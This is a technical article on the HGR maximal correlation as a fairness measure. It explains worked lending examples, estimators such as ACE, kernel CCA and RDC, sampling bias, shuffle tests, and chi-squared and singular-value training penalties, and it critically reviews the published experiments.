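With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the formula reduces to something an auditor can work out by hand. Let p be one group's share of applicants and q the overall approval rate. HGR is then the absolute Pearson correlation, and the covariance is p(1 − p) times the demographic parity gap. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives

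HGR = gap × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)).

If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 0.6 and 0.4, then p and q are both 0.5, the square roots cancel, and HGR equals the gap of 0.2. If the group with the lower rate shrinks and both rates stay the same, HGR falls:

| Share of the group approved at 0.4 | Overall approval rate | Gap | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.161 |
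| 5% | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.089 |
| 1% | 0.598 | 0.2 | 0.041 |

Someone in the disadvantaged group is equally badly off in every row. If an auditor reports only "HGR = 0.089", the reader cannot tell how large the gap in approval rates is. With an overall approval rate of 0.59, that value means a gap of 0.09 if the groups are equal in size, 0.2 if the smaller group is 5% of applicants, and 0.44 if it is 1%.

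HGR also depends on how common approval is, so it can rank lenders differently from the usual tests. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 90% of another, equally large group has an HGR of 0.197, more than twice that of the lender in the 5% row, although its gap is only 0.09 compared with 0.2. The lender in the 5% row fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the other passes with 0.91, but an auditor who ranked the two by HGR would investigate the one that passes.

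That ranking has some merit. The second lender refuses one group ten times as often as the other, which the four-fifths rule doesn't measure because it compares only approval rates. The second lender's disparity also affects more people. Per 1,000 applicants, its disadvantaged group gets 45 fewer loans than it would at the other group's approval rate, compared with 10 fewer at the first lender. But demographic parity requires equal approval rates for every group, however small, while HGR weights groups by size.

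HGR is easier to interpret as a limit on guessing. *Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (Li and El Gamal, 2014) uses it to measure how much an encrypted message reveals. If every message is equally likely, an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted text can guess a yes-or-no fact that is true of half the messages with probability at most (1 + HGR)/2. The same argument applies to two groups of equal size. If their approval rates are 0.6 and 0.4, HGR is 0.2 and the limit is 60%. Someone who sees only the decision can reach that limit by guessing the favoured group after an approval and the other group after a refusal. If one group is only 5% of the population, always guessing the larger group is already right 95% of the time, so a limit of this kind is of little use for judging how the smaller group fares.

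An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by publishing the group shares and the overall approval rate next to HGR. For two groups, this is enough to recover the size of the gap. For more groups the auditor also needs to publish g, because each group's approval rate is

q + HGR × √(q(1 − q)) × g(s).

For group C in the earlier table this gives 0.51 + 0.227 × 0.4999 × (−1.85) = 0.30. It would be simpler to publish the approval rates directly. HGR is more useful when the output is a score or the attribute is continuous, and there is no short list of rates to publish.

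### Continuous scores and ages

For continuous variables, probability densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The matrix becomes a function of two continuous variables,

Q(y, s) = p(y, s) / √(p(y) p(s)),

which mathematicians call an integral kernel. (It has nothing to do with the similarity kernels in HSIC.) It turns a function b into a new function whose value at y is ∫ Q(y, s) b(s) ds, just as a matrix turns one list into another. The proof goes through as before: constant functions give the value 1, the mean condition excludes them, and HGR is the next singular value. Asoodeh and colleagues describe the same object as an operator that takes a function of one variable and returns its average at each value of the other. That version does not require a density.

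The chi-squared divergence becomes ∬ Q(y, s)² dy ds − 1, which can be infinite. For example, if a score depends only on age and rises steadily with it, HGR is 1 and χ² is infinite. When χ² is finite, the singular values form a sequence that shrinks to zero, and Rényi's condition for the existence of a maximising pair holds.

The two measures can differ greatly for jointly Gaussian variables. If their correlation ρ is positive, the singular values after the first are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, which are the correlations between the variables' Hermite polynomials. *Discovering Causal Relationships using Proxy Variables under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) restates this result. The squares of these singular values add up to χ² = ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

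| Correlation ρ | HGR² | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 49 |

Near independence, χ² is almost the same as HGR². Under strong dependence it is a very loose upper bound.

If the attribute is continuous and the decision is yes or no, HGR² = χ² still holds, and both equal the variance of the approval rate across attribute values divided by q(1 − q). Suppose the approval rate rises linearly with age rank, from 0.3 for the youngest applicant to 0.7 for the oldest. The rate has variance 0.4²/12 = 0.0133 and the overall approval rate q is 0.5, so HGR is √(0.0133/0.25) = 0.23. Splitting applicants at the median age gives rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and an HGR of 0.2, which understates the dependence.

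Exact HGR values for two continuous variables are rare. Asoodeh and colleagues cite one family beyond the Gaussian, found by Bryc and co-authors, in which X and an independent noise term N follow the same stable distribution with index α. HGR between X and X + λN is then 1/√(1 + λ^α), where λ sets the amount of noise. The Gaussian distribution has α = 2. The Cauchy distribution has α = 1, and its tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, so Pearson correlation is undefined but HGR still exists. Adding noise does not always lower HGR. If X lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is +1 or −1, X can still be recovered exactly from the sum, so HGR stays at 1.

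Viswanath and Clifford take a more general approach, restricting f and g to weighted sums of a fixed set of functions, such as 1, x, x² and x³. This again reduces the problem to a singular value calculation on a finite matrix, whose entries are the average products of those functions. The result is the largest correlation these sums can reach, so it is never above the true HGR.

The exact formula therefore takes little computation for a lender with two decisions and a few groups, but ten yes-or-no characteristics considered together produce a table with 1,024 columns. Kinjo and Ohkubo avoided building the table for a physical model with 2³² configurations, about 4 billion, and came within 0.00004 of the exact HGR. But they started from a known probability distribution, which a lender does not have. Viswanath and Clifford point out that the number of probabilities to estimate grows with the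 product of the two variables' numbers of values, so variables with many values require vast amounts of data. A table of scores recorded to three decimals and ages in whole years from 18 to 80 has about 63,000 cells, most of which would be empty in a sample of 10,000 applicants.

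## 1985 to 2013: estimating the coefficient from a sample

A lender has records of past applicants but not the joint probabilities in the exact formula. The obvious estimate, the largest correlation over all f and g within the sample, is always 1 when no two applicants share a score or an age.

Suppose four applicants aged 23, 37, 51 and 64 have scores of 0.62, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.48. Let g map each age to that applicant's score, so that g(23) = 0.62, and let f leave the scores unchanged. Then f and g agree for every applicant, so their correlation is 1. The same construction works for any number of applicants, even if the lender drew the scores at random. *The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf, 2013) makes this argument with two independent Gaussian variables, whose true HGR is 0. *Kernel Independent Component Analysis* (Bach and Jordan, 2002) gives a simpler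 pair, in which f is 1 for one applicant's score and 0 for all other scores, and g does the same with that applicant's age.

Functions like these are useless for the next applicant, so every estimator has to limit f and g somehow. A tight limit can exclude functions that would reveal real dependence. For instance, if f and g can only be straight lines, the estimate is the Pearson correlation, which is 0 in the three-age example. With a loose limit, the estimate can show dependence that does not exist. Every estimator faces this trade-off, which Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) describe in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* as one between bias and variance.

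### Alternating conditional expectations

Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, introduced an algorithm called alternating conditional expectations, or ACE, which they published in a journal in 1985. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed f, the best g is the average of f(Ŷ) at each value of S. The steps are:

1. Start with f(Ŷ) equal to the output, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.
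2. Set g(s) to the average of f(Ŷ) among people with attribute value s.
3. Set f(y) to the average of g(S) among people with output y, and rescale it to variance 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mean squared difference between f(Ŷ) and g(S) stops falling.

The smallest possible difference is 1 − HGR², so the final value gives the estimate.

This works because the starting f is a weighted sum of the functions f₂, f₃, … that belong to the singular values σ₂, σ₃, …, and each round, apart from the rescaling, multiplies the weight on f₂ by σ₂² and the weight on f₃ by σ₃². For jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5, these factors are 0.25 and 0.0625, so each round makes the weight on f₃ four times smaller relative to the weight on f₂. Five rounds make it about a thousand times smaller.

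But the starting function must have a nonzero component along f₂. In the three-age example, a lender who starts from the age code (−1, 0, 1) gets only zeros, because the code averages 0 among both approved and refused applicants. Starting from the decision gives the right answer in one round.

With a sample, the averages are simple to compute for categories such as race. For exact ages, Breiman and Friedman replace the average at each age with the value at that age of a straight line fitted to applicants of similar ages. They choose how many applicants to include in each fit by cross-validation, checking how well the line predicts points left out of the fit. This smoothing is the only limit on f and g. If each fit included only one applicant, the estimate would go back to 1.

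Breiman and Friedman tested for overfitting on simulated data with known best transformations and a true HGR of 0.8165. Over 100 data sets of 200 points each, the correlation between the known transformations averaged 0.814, and the ACE estimate averaged 0.808. They called the amount of overfitting surprisingly small. But a correlation of 0.8 is an easy case, and a fairness audit usually has to tell a small dependence from none. According to the page for *acepack*, an R package that includes ACE, a related method works better when the correlation is low.

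Breiman and Friedman proved that ACE converges when the joint distribution is known, but for samples they could prove it only for a narrow class of smoothers that they did not recommend. In more than 1,000 runs they saw one failure, on a contrived data set. *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets* (Huang and Xu, 2019) derives formulas for how quickly the probability of error in the estimated functions falls as the sample grows.

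### Kernel canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, takes two lists of features and finds the weighted sum of each list that makes the two sums most correlated. Bach and Jordan applied it to kernel features. With a Gaussian kernel, f is a weighted sum of n bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each applicant's score, and g is the same kind of sum with bumps centred on the ages. A weighted sum of n bumps can match any n values, so this estimate is also 1 whenever the data points are distinct.

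Their remedy is to change the quantity that the search maximises to

Cov(f, g) / √[(Var f + κ‖f‖²)(Var g + κ‖g‖²)],

where ‖f‖ is a number that grows as f becomes more jagged, and κ is a small positive constant. Consider again the function that is 1 for one applicant and 0 for the rest. Among 1,000 applicants its variance is about 0.001, while ‖f‖² is at least 1 with a Gaussian kernel. With κ = 0.01, this pair now contributes at most 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09, instead of 1. A smooth function that separates younger from older applicants has a variance of perhaps 0.25, so the same κ hardly affects it.

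For a Gaussian kernel of any width, the true value of this quantity is zero only if the variables are independent. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton (2007), in *Statistical Consistency of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, showed that the estimated functions converge to the true ones if κ shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so κ should be ten times smaller when there is a thousand times more data. This rate doesn't determine κ for a single data set, so a lender still has to choose both κ and the kernel width, and both choices affect the estimate.

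### The randomized dependence coefficient

Lopez-Paz and colleagues limit f and g by drawing a small number of functions at random. Their randomized dependence coefficient, or RDC, has three steps:

1. Replace every value with its rank divided by n. The ages 23, 37, 51 and 64 become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any change of units that keeps the order, such as taking the logarithm of income, then leaves the result unchanged.
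2. Draw ten random frequencies w and offsets b for each variable, and compute sin(wu + b) and cos(wu + b) for each rank u. This gives 20 wavy features of the score and 20 of the age.
3. Use canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of the score features and the weighted sum of the age features that correlate most. Their correlation is the RDC.

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proved that choosing the frequencies at random instead of optimising them adds only a limited error, which shrinks as the number of features grows. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) argues for keeping that number low to prevent overfitting and reduce computation. With as many random features as applicants, spurious perfect correlations return. With infinitely many features and no ranking step, RDC would become kernel canonical correlation.

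The paper's comparison table lists RDC as having Rényi's properties, but it does not satisfy all of them. Its use of ranks makes it invariant to increasing changes of scale, whereas Rényi required invariance to every one-to-one recoding. Bach and Jordan also point out that when f and g come from a finite set of features, a correlation of zero no longer guarantees independence, so RDC can miss a dependence that its 20 curves cannot represent.

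*The Randomized Dependence Coefficient* reports tests of RDC on eight patterns, including a line, a step, a circle and a mixture of sine waves. For each pattern, the tests used 500 samples of 500 points, added increasing amounts of noise, and measured how often each method detected the dependence. RDC did well on the circle and the sine mixture. It did worse on the straight line, because it fitted the noise, and on the step, because the sines and cosines it uses are smooth. The step matters for fairness because a lender who refuses everyone under 25 produces that shape.

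Its main advantage was speed. The average times in seconds were:

| Sample size | Pearson | RDC | ACE | Distance correlation | Kernel canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.34 | 166 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 60 | over 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 5.4 | over 600 | over 600 |

ACE nearly matches RDC in speed, although ACE ran as compiled code and RDC as slower interpreted code. The running time for kernel canonical correlation is longer than necessary, since Bach and Jordan had already described an approximation that takes time roughly proportional to the sample size. The last experiment used dependence measures to select input variables for regression on real data sets, and RDC gave the lowest error on most of them. None of the experiments involved fairness.

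RDC's value also changes with the random frequencies. Giuliani and Lombardi ran it with 30 random seeds and saw constant small fluctuations and a few larger jumps. A lender and a regulator could get different values from the same records unless they agreed on a seed.

### The upward bias under independence

Grouped data overfit less than exact ages, but they still overfit. Suppose a yes-or-no decision is independent of an attribute with k groups, and the true approval rate is q in all of them. In a sample of n people, a group with m members has an observed approval rate that differs from q by chance, with variance q(1 − q)/m. HGR² weights this by the group's share, m/n, so each group contributes q(1 − q)/n whatever its size. The k groups together contribute k times that amount, minus one share because the overall approval rate comes from the same sample. Dividing by the variance of the decision,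 q(1 − q), gives

average of estimated HGR² ≈ (k − 1)/n.

The true value is 0. The square root of the average shows the size of HGR that a perfectly fair lender should expect to see:

| Sample size | 2 groups | 6 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With 200 applicants and 20 groups, the attribute would typically appear to an auditor to explain about a tenth of the variance in decisions when it actually explains none. For n people in k groups, the exact average over all ways of matching people to groups is (k − 1)/(n − 1). This reaches 1 when every person is a separate group, which is the same failure as with exact ages.

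The inflation is less noticeable when there is real dependence. The lender with three groups and approval rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 has a true HGR of 0.227, and a sample of 200 would typically give an estimate of about 0.25.

The same reasoning applies when g is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the number of features replacing k − 1. With RDC's 20 features of age, the estimate for a yes-or-no decision and 200 people can therefore rise to about 0.32 even if the decision is independent of age. The actual inflation is smaller because some of the features are nearly identical curves, and the software discards redundant features.

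Other fairness measures have the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that common measures of disparity between groups do not account for sampling noise, and that the error is especially large when some groups are small. Combinations of race and ten-year age band often contain only one person. Auditors then either report a misleading disparity or drop the small groups, which excludes people who may already be marginalised. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that the bias varies with the grouping, so auditors cannot fairly compare disparities across two ways of dividing the same people. An inflated estimate may also prompt an unnecessary correction that reduces accuracy.

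One remedy is to subtract the expected noise. The workshop's version takes the variance of the group rates, subtracts the average squared standard error, and replaces negative results with zero. *A bias-correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T* (Bergsma, 2013) similarly corrects Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories that equals HGR when the decision is yes or no. The main step subtracts (k − 1)/(n − 1) from the squared estimate. In simulations, the correction helped most with large tables and small samples, and made little difference for two groups and two decisions.

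### Shuffling the attribute

Shuffling gives a baseline for any estimator, including those with no formula for the bias. The auditor keeps the outputs fixed, randomly reassigns the attribute values among the applicants, and recomputes the estimate in the same way. This preserves the distribution of each list but removes any link between them. Repeating it many times shows what values the estimator returns for this sample when the output and the attribute are independent.

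With 200 applicants and a yes-or-no decision, about 95% of shuffles give an HGR below 0.14 for two groups and below 0.39 for 20 equal groups. An estimate of 0.31 is therefore unremarkable with 20 groups, but fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would reach it with two.

The comparison also gives a p-value. The auditor counts the shuffles whose estimate is at least as high as the estimate from the real data, adds 1, and divides by the number of shuffles plus 1. *Lancaster correlation* (2023) uses 999 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the output and the attribute are independent, every ordering of the sample, including the observed one, is equally likely, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this works for any statistic. *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence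 testing* (2026) proves it for samples of any size, even when the analyst tries several settings and keeps the highest result, as long as each shuffle repeats the same search.

*Kernel Hypothesis Testing with Set-valued Data* (2019) applies shuffling to RDC, but counts only shuffled values strictly larger than the observed one and does not add 1. Its p-value can therefore be exactly 0, which a finite number of shuffles cannot justify.

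With a million applicants, even a trivial dependence gives a low p-value. If there are 200 applicants in 20 groups, the test flags only estimates of about 0.39 or higher. It can therefore miss serious disparities, so a high p-value does not show that the lender is fair. To test equalized odds, the auditor shuffles the attribute only among people with the same true outcome.

### From detection to training

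A training penalty needs a gradient, which measures how the penalty changes when each applicant's score moves slightly. Training uses it to determine how to adjust the model. RDC has no useful gradient because it first converts scores to ranks. Raising a score from 0.620 to 0.621 leaves every rank unchanged unless the applicant overtakes someone, so RDC stays constant and then jumps, as approval rates do. ACE produces its estimate by smoothing repeatedly in a loop, and Breiman and Friedman, who wanted better regressions, did not need its derivative.

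Giuliani and Lombardi's claim that the older estimators could detect correlation but not enforce a chosen level of it is too sweeping for kernel canonical correlation. Bach and Jordan designed their version for independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, such as individual voices recorded by several microphones. They minimised the dependence between the recovered signals and worked out how to compute the derivatives efficiently. The method was therefore close to a fairness penalty in 2002, though nobody seems to have used it as one before researchers turned to density estimates in 2019, and later to neural networks and polynomials.

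Differentiable estimates of HGR are still biased upward. Models usually train on small batches, and in a batch of 200 people from 20 groups, a perfectly fair yes-or-no classifier has an average estimated HGR² of about 0.095. Penalizing that estimate pushes the model to remove differences between groups that are due only to chance.

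## 2019: a chi-squared penalty for continuous attributes

Mary and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo worked around the missing gradient by estimating the joint density of output and attribute with smooth curves. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in June 2019, proposed HGR as a measure of unfairness for continuous attributes and the chi-squared divergence χ² as the quantity to penalise. Since χ² is never smaller than HGR², bringing χ² close to zero also brings HGR close to zero.

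### The penalty step by step

A batch might contain n = 200 applicants, each with a score and an age. The classifier's output here is the score, because a decision has no usable gradient.

1. Rescale the scores and the ages to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Place a small two-dimensional Gaussian bump at each applicant's point (score, age) and average the 200 bumps. This average is the kernel density estimate, p̂(y, s) = (1/n) Σ φ(y − ŷᵢ) φ(s − sᵢ), where φ is a bell curve whose standard deviation h is the bandwidth.
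3. Evaluate p̂ on a grid of, say, 50 scores by 50 ages, and divide by the total so that the 2,500 values sum to 1. The result is an ordinary table of joint probabilities.
4. Add up the rows and columns to get the marginals, and compute Q(y, s) as for any other table.
5. Sum the squared entries of Q and subtract 1 to get χ². Add λχ² to the batch's prediction loss and adjust the model.

If an applicant's score rises from 0.620 to 0.621, that applicant's bump shifts and slightly changes every nearby cell of the table. χ² therefore has a gradient with respect to every score, and computing χ² requires no singular value decomposition.

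The bumps also replace the age bands. A common choice of bandwidth is Silverman's rule, which gives h = n^(−1/6) for two rescaled variables. For a batch of 200, that is 0.41 standard deviations. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, each applicant is spread over roughly 6 years in either direction, so people aged 25 and 26 count as almost the same. This avoids threshold effects, though someone still has to choose the bandwidth.

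### Demographic parity and equalized odds

For demographic parity, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × χ²(Ŷ, S).

For equalized odds, Mary and colleagues start from a constraint. Among people with the same true outcome y, the HGR between output and attribute must not exceed a tolerance ε, and this must hold for every y. They write HGR∞ for the largest of these values. They then relax the constraint into a penalty, the sum of the χ² values:

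prediction loss + λ × Σ χ²(Ŷ, S given Y = y), summed over y.

A lender would compute one χ² among borrowers who repaid and another among those who defaulted, then add the two. Each is at least the square of the corresponding HGR, so the sum is at least HGR∞². The relaxed objective no longer includes the limit ε, so a lender who wants an HGR of at most 0.2 has to train with several values of λ and check which models meet that limit.

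If the true outcome is also continuous, such as a crime rate, conditioning on it requires a joint density of three variables, and a grid with 50 points per variable grows from 2,500 cells to 125,000.

### Tests with two groups

The experiments in the slides all test equalized odds. The first set has yes-or-no outcomes and two groups, and repeats a comparison from *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018). The measure of unfairness is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates among people whose true outcome was favourable. It covers only half of equalized odds, since it ignores people whose true outcome was unfavourable.

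Donini and colleagues proposed the main competitor, FERM. It is a support vector machine (a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin) constrained so that, among people with a favourable true outcome, the average signed score is nearly the same in both groups. The table gives accuracy and then the gap, both in percent, with the spread after the ±.

| Dataset | Naive SVM | FERM | Neural network | Network with χ² penalty |
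|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80, 9 | 77, 1 | 84, 14 | 83, 3 |
| German Credit | 74±5, 12±5 | 73±4, 5±3 | 74±4, 47±19 | 73±3, 25±14 |
| Arrhythmia | 75±4, 11±3 | 75±5, 5±2 | 74±7, 19±14 | 75±6, 15±9 |
| Drug | 81±2, 22±4 | 79±3, 10±5 | 79±3, 15±16 | 78±5, 0±0 |
| COMPAS | 72±1, 14±2 | 96±1, 9±2 | 97±0, 1±0 | 96±0, 0±0 |

The penalty does best on the Adult dataset, where it cuts the gap from 14 points to 3 and lowers accuracy by only one point. FERM cuts the gap to 1 point, but its 77% accuracy is barely above the roughly 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone.

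The results on German Credit are much less convincing. The penalty cuts the gap from 47 to 25 points, but the spreads are 19 and 14, and the penalised network still has twice the gap of a support vector machine with no fairness constraint. The unpenalised network was far more unequal than the other classifiers. Mary and colleagues acknowledge that smaller datasets are difficult for their method and attribute this to the neural network. Arrhythmia shows the same pattern, with a change of 4 points that is well within the noise.

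The Drug result, a gap of 0±0 at 78% accuracy, looks too good. If the test data held 100 people with a favourable outcome in each group, and the network approved 80% of them in both, chance alone would make the measured gap vary by about 6 points from run to run. A gap of 0±0 is hard to get at that accuracy unless the network gave nearly all of these people the same decision.

The COMPAS accuracies are not comparable. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who reoffends. Two support vector machines in the slides reach 72% and 73%, while FERM reaches 96% and the networks 96% and 97%. FERM is a support vector machine with an extra restriction, which cannot plausibly add 23 points of accuracy. More likely, the rows used different inputs or a different target. The public COMPAS file contains fields that officials filled in after a new arrest, and a model that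 uses them has access to the answer. Until someone accounts for the difference, the COMPAS column is not evidence for or against the penalty. A classifier that is right 97% of the time can also have only a small gap, and the network's was 1 point before any penalty.

With two groups, χ² equals HGR², so these results don't show whether χ² is a good substitute for HGR when the attribute is continuous.

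### Crime rates in US communities

The experiment with continuous variables uses the Communities and Crime dataset. Lee and colleagues, who later reran the comparison, describe a version with 1,794 communities for training and 200 for testing. The model predicts a community's crime rate from 121 statistics, and the sensitive attribute is the percentage of Black residents. Both are continuous, so there are no groups to compare and no yes-or-no decision.

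Mary and colleagues trained linear regression on the full data at every step, and deep neural networks on batches of 200 with the Adam optimiser. They varied λ from 1/16 to 64 and plotted prediction error against HGR∞. They also tried two other penalties. One was the mutual information, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint density and the product of its marginals. The other was a simpler L2 penalty on how the prediction depends on the attribute given the true crime rate.

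The deep networks became fairer with a smaller increase in error than the linear models. In the plots, the deep networks have mean squared errors of around 0.02 to 0.03, while the error axis for the linear models runs up to 1. Training on batches was smooth with both density-based penalties but not with the L2 penalty.

HGR∞ for the deep networks stays at about 0.4 to 0.5, far from independence, though part of that may be noise. HGR∞ is a maximum over crime-rate levels, and with only a few hundred communities, each level has few of them, so the estimate would be well above zero even for a fair model. Shuffling the attribute among communities with similar crime rates would show how much of the 0.4 is noise.

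The choice of unfairness measure also matters, because the penalty and the score used to evaluate it both come from a density estimate. Lee and colleagues compared the χ² penalty with their own neural penalty on this dataset. Their penalty was no better when they measured unfairness with the HGR∞ of Mary and colleagues, but modestly better when they used a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information.

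### How loose the bound is

For jointly Gaussian variables with a correlation ρ of 0.9, HGR² is 0.81 and χ², which equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), is 4.26. Training depends on the slope, which differs even more between the two. The slope of χ² is 1/(1 − ρ²)² times that of HGR², a factor of 28 at ρ = 0.9, 1.8 at 0.5 and 1.02 at 0.1.

Suppose the most accurate model has a correlation of 0.9 between score and age, and moving to a correlation of ρ adds (0.9 − ρ)² to the prediction loss. Training then settles at these correlations:

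| λ | Penalty on HGR² | Penalty on χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

χ² over-penalises when dependence is strong and the lender wants to remove only some of it. The excess matters little to a lender aiming for parity. In this example it is also easy to correct, since a λ of about 0.011 on χ² gives the same 0.82 as a λ of 0.1 on HGR².

No choice of λ helps when HGR and χ² rank models differently. Consider a lender with four kinds of loan and four equally large groups. Each applicant gets the kind associated with their group with probability 0.4, and otherwise a random one of the four. The three singular values after the first are all 0.4, so HGR is 0.4 and χ² is 0.48. Another lender makes yes-or-no decisions with an HGR of 0.5, and so a χ² of 0.25. HGR ranks the second lender as worse, while χ² ranks the first as worse by a factor of nearly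 two. I would not call either ranking wrong, but someone who trains with χ² and reports HGR should expect the two to disagree sometimes.

The bound is still zero exactly when the output and the sensitive attribute are independent, because no term of χ² can be negative, so the sum is zero only when every term is. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) uses the same divergence under another name for this reason, and shows that it also bounds mutual information and the gaps between group rates.

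### Bandwidth, grid and small batches

All of this concerns the true χ². Training uses an estimate, and the bandwidth changes it a good deal. Blurring the points is equivalent to adding independent noise with variance h² to each rescaled variable, which reduces a Gaussian correlation from ρ to ρ/(1 + h²). At Silverman's bandwidth for 200 people, 0.9 becomes 0.77. A narrower bandwidth blurs less but finds more dependence where none exists, because each bump covers fewer neighbours. For Gaussian scores and ages in a batch of 200, the approximate values are:

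| Bandwidth | χ² when ρ = 0.9, before sampling noise (true value 4.26) | Average χ² under independence (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.21 | 2.9 | 0.25 |

The blurring therefore removes most of the looseness, but it can also break the bound. At ρ = 0.5, HGR² is 0.25, while the blurred χ² is 0.22 before sampling noise. χ² is guaranteed to be at least HGR² for the true density, but an auditor can't rely on this for the estimate.

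Blurring also hides sharp patterns. If a lender refuses everyone under 25, the approval rate jumps at that age, but a bandwidth of 6 years smooths the jump into a gradual rise. Very small groups are missing from most batches. If 0.1% of applicants are under 18, about four in five batches of 200 contain none of them. *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* raises a related objection to density-based estimates of mutual information, which are sensitive to errors in the densities because they depend on a ratio of them. The same ratio appears in χ².

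The grid makes the method slow. Each step evaluates every applicant's bump at every grid point, so 200 applicants and 2,500 points take 500,000 evaluations, and each further sensitive attribute multiplies the number of points by 50. Lee and colleagues timed the χ² method at just under a minute per iteration on Communities and Crime, and found their neural penalty about five times faster. They also point out that the χ² method treats categories such as race in the same way as continuous values, which wastes time when counting would be enough.

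They then trained a network without any penalty and gave it five more training steps using only ten communities whose sensitive attribute was known. After those steps, the χ² version was still far from its original prediction error, while the neural penalty had nearly matched ordinary training. The χ² penalty relies on a density estimate, and ten points are too few for a good one.

Small batches cause a further problem, because χ² depends on squared differences, and its average over many batches is not the χ² of the whole dataset. If the approval gap between two groups is +0.2 in one batch and −0.2 in the next, the average gap is 0 but the average squared gap is 0.04. The gradient is biased for the same reason, and Lowy and colleagues note that the method of Mary and colleagues therefore has no guarantee of converging.

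Lowy and colleagues tested the effect of batch size by training logistic regression on the Adult dataset for demographic parity, with sex as the attribute and batch sizes from 1 to 64. For comparison they used a deliberately crude method that replaces the model's output with the majority label at random, more often when more fairness is wanted. At a batch size of 1, the penalty of Mary and colleagues did no better than this method. This is unavoidable for a penalty of this type, because the joint density estimated from a single example is the product of a density for the score and a density for the attribute, so the estimated χ² is zero whatever the model does. Lowy and colleagues' own estimator, which works for categorical attributes and keeps information from one batch to the next, came close to its full-data results with batches of four.

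## 2019 to 2022: training penalties computed from the singular values

When the sensitive attribute is categorical, training does not need a density estimate. Counting people gives the table of joint probabilities, from which the singular values of Q can be computed. The largest is always 1 and carries no information, so the penalties use the rest. Baharlouei and colleagues penalise the largest remaining one, which is HGR. Lee and colleagues penalise several of them, and Lowy and colleagues penalise the sum of the squares of all of them, which is χ².

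Baharlouei et al. and Lowy et al. add up predicted probabilities, because counting decisions would give no gradient. If four applicants in a group score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the table records an approval rate of 0.6, the average score, although a threshold of 0.5 would approve three of the four. Both penalties therefore treat the classifier's output as a label sampled from its predicted probabilities.

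### One singular value: Rényi fair inference

Baharlouei and colleagues train a classifier to minimise

prediction loss + λ × HGR²(Ŷ, S).

HGR² is the largest value of ‖Qv‖², the squared length of the list that Q produces from v, where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the square roots of the group shares. Training therefore becomes a min-max problem:

minimise over the model, maximise over v: prediction loss + λ‖Qv‖².

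The algorithm for any number of groups repeats three steps:

1. Average the model's probabilities overall and within each group, and compute Q.
2. Set v to the second singular vector of Q, which solves the inner maximisation exactly.
3. Keep v fixed and move the model's parameters one step in the direction that lowers the objective.

Step 3 can compute the gradient with v fixed, even though the best v changes with the model, because a small change in v has no first-order effect on the objective at its maximum over v. The exception is when the second and third singular values are equal. Several choices of v are then equally good, and the objective is not differentiable.

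The algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps to reach a point where the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective has norm at most ε. Making ε ten times smaller can therefore take 10,000 times as many steps. The classifier at that point may not be the best one, since the objective can have many flat points.

### A closed-form step for two groups

With two groups, the inner problem has one weight w(y) for each label, and its solution is a simple formula:

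w(y) = (first group's share of the people with label y) − 1/2.

Each person counts towards a label in proportion to their probability of getting it. The penalty is then λ times the average of w(y)² over the labels, weighted by how common each label is.

Suppose two groups are equally large and their average approval probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The first group makes up 60% of the approved and 40% of the refused, so the weights are 0.1 and −0.1 and the average square is 0.01. HGR² is four times that, 0.04, which is the square of the HGR of 0.2 for these rates. The gradient of the penalty with respect to an applicant's approval probability is 0.2λ in the first group and −0.2λ in the second. Training therefore lowers the first group's scores and raises the second's until the two weights are equal, when the penalty's gradient is zero for every applicant.

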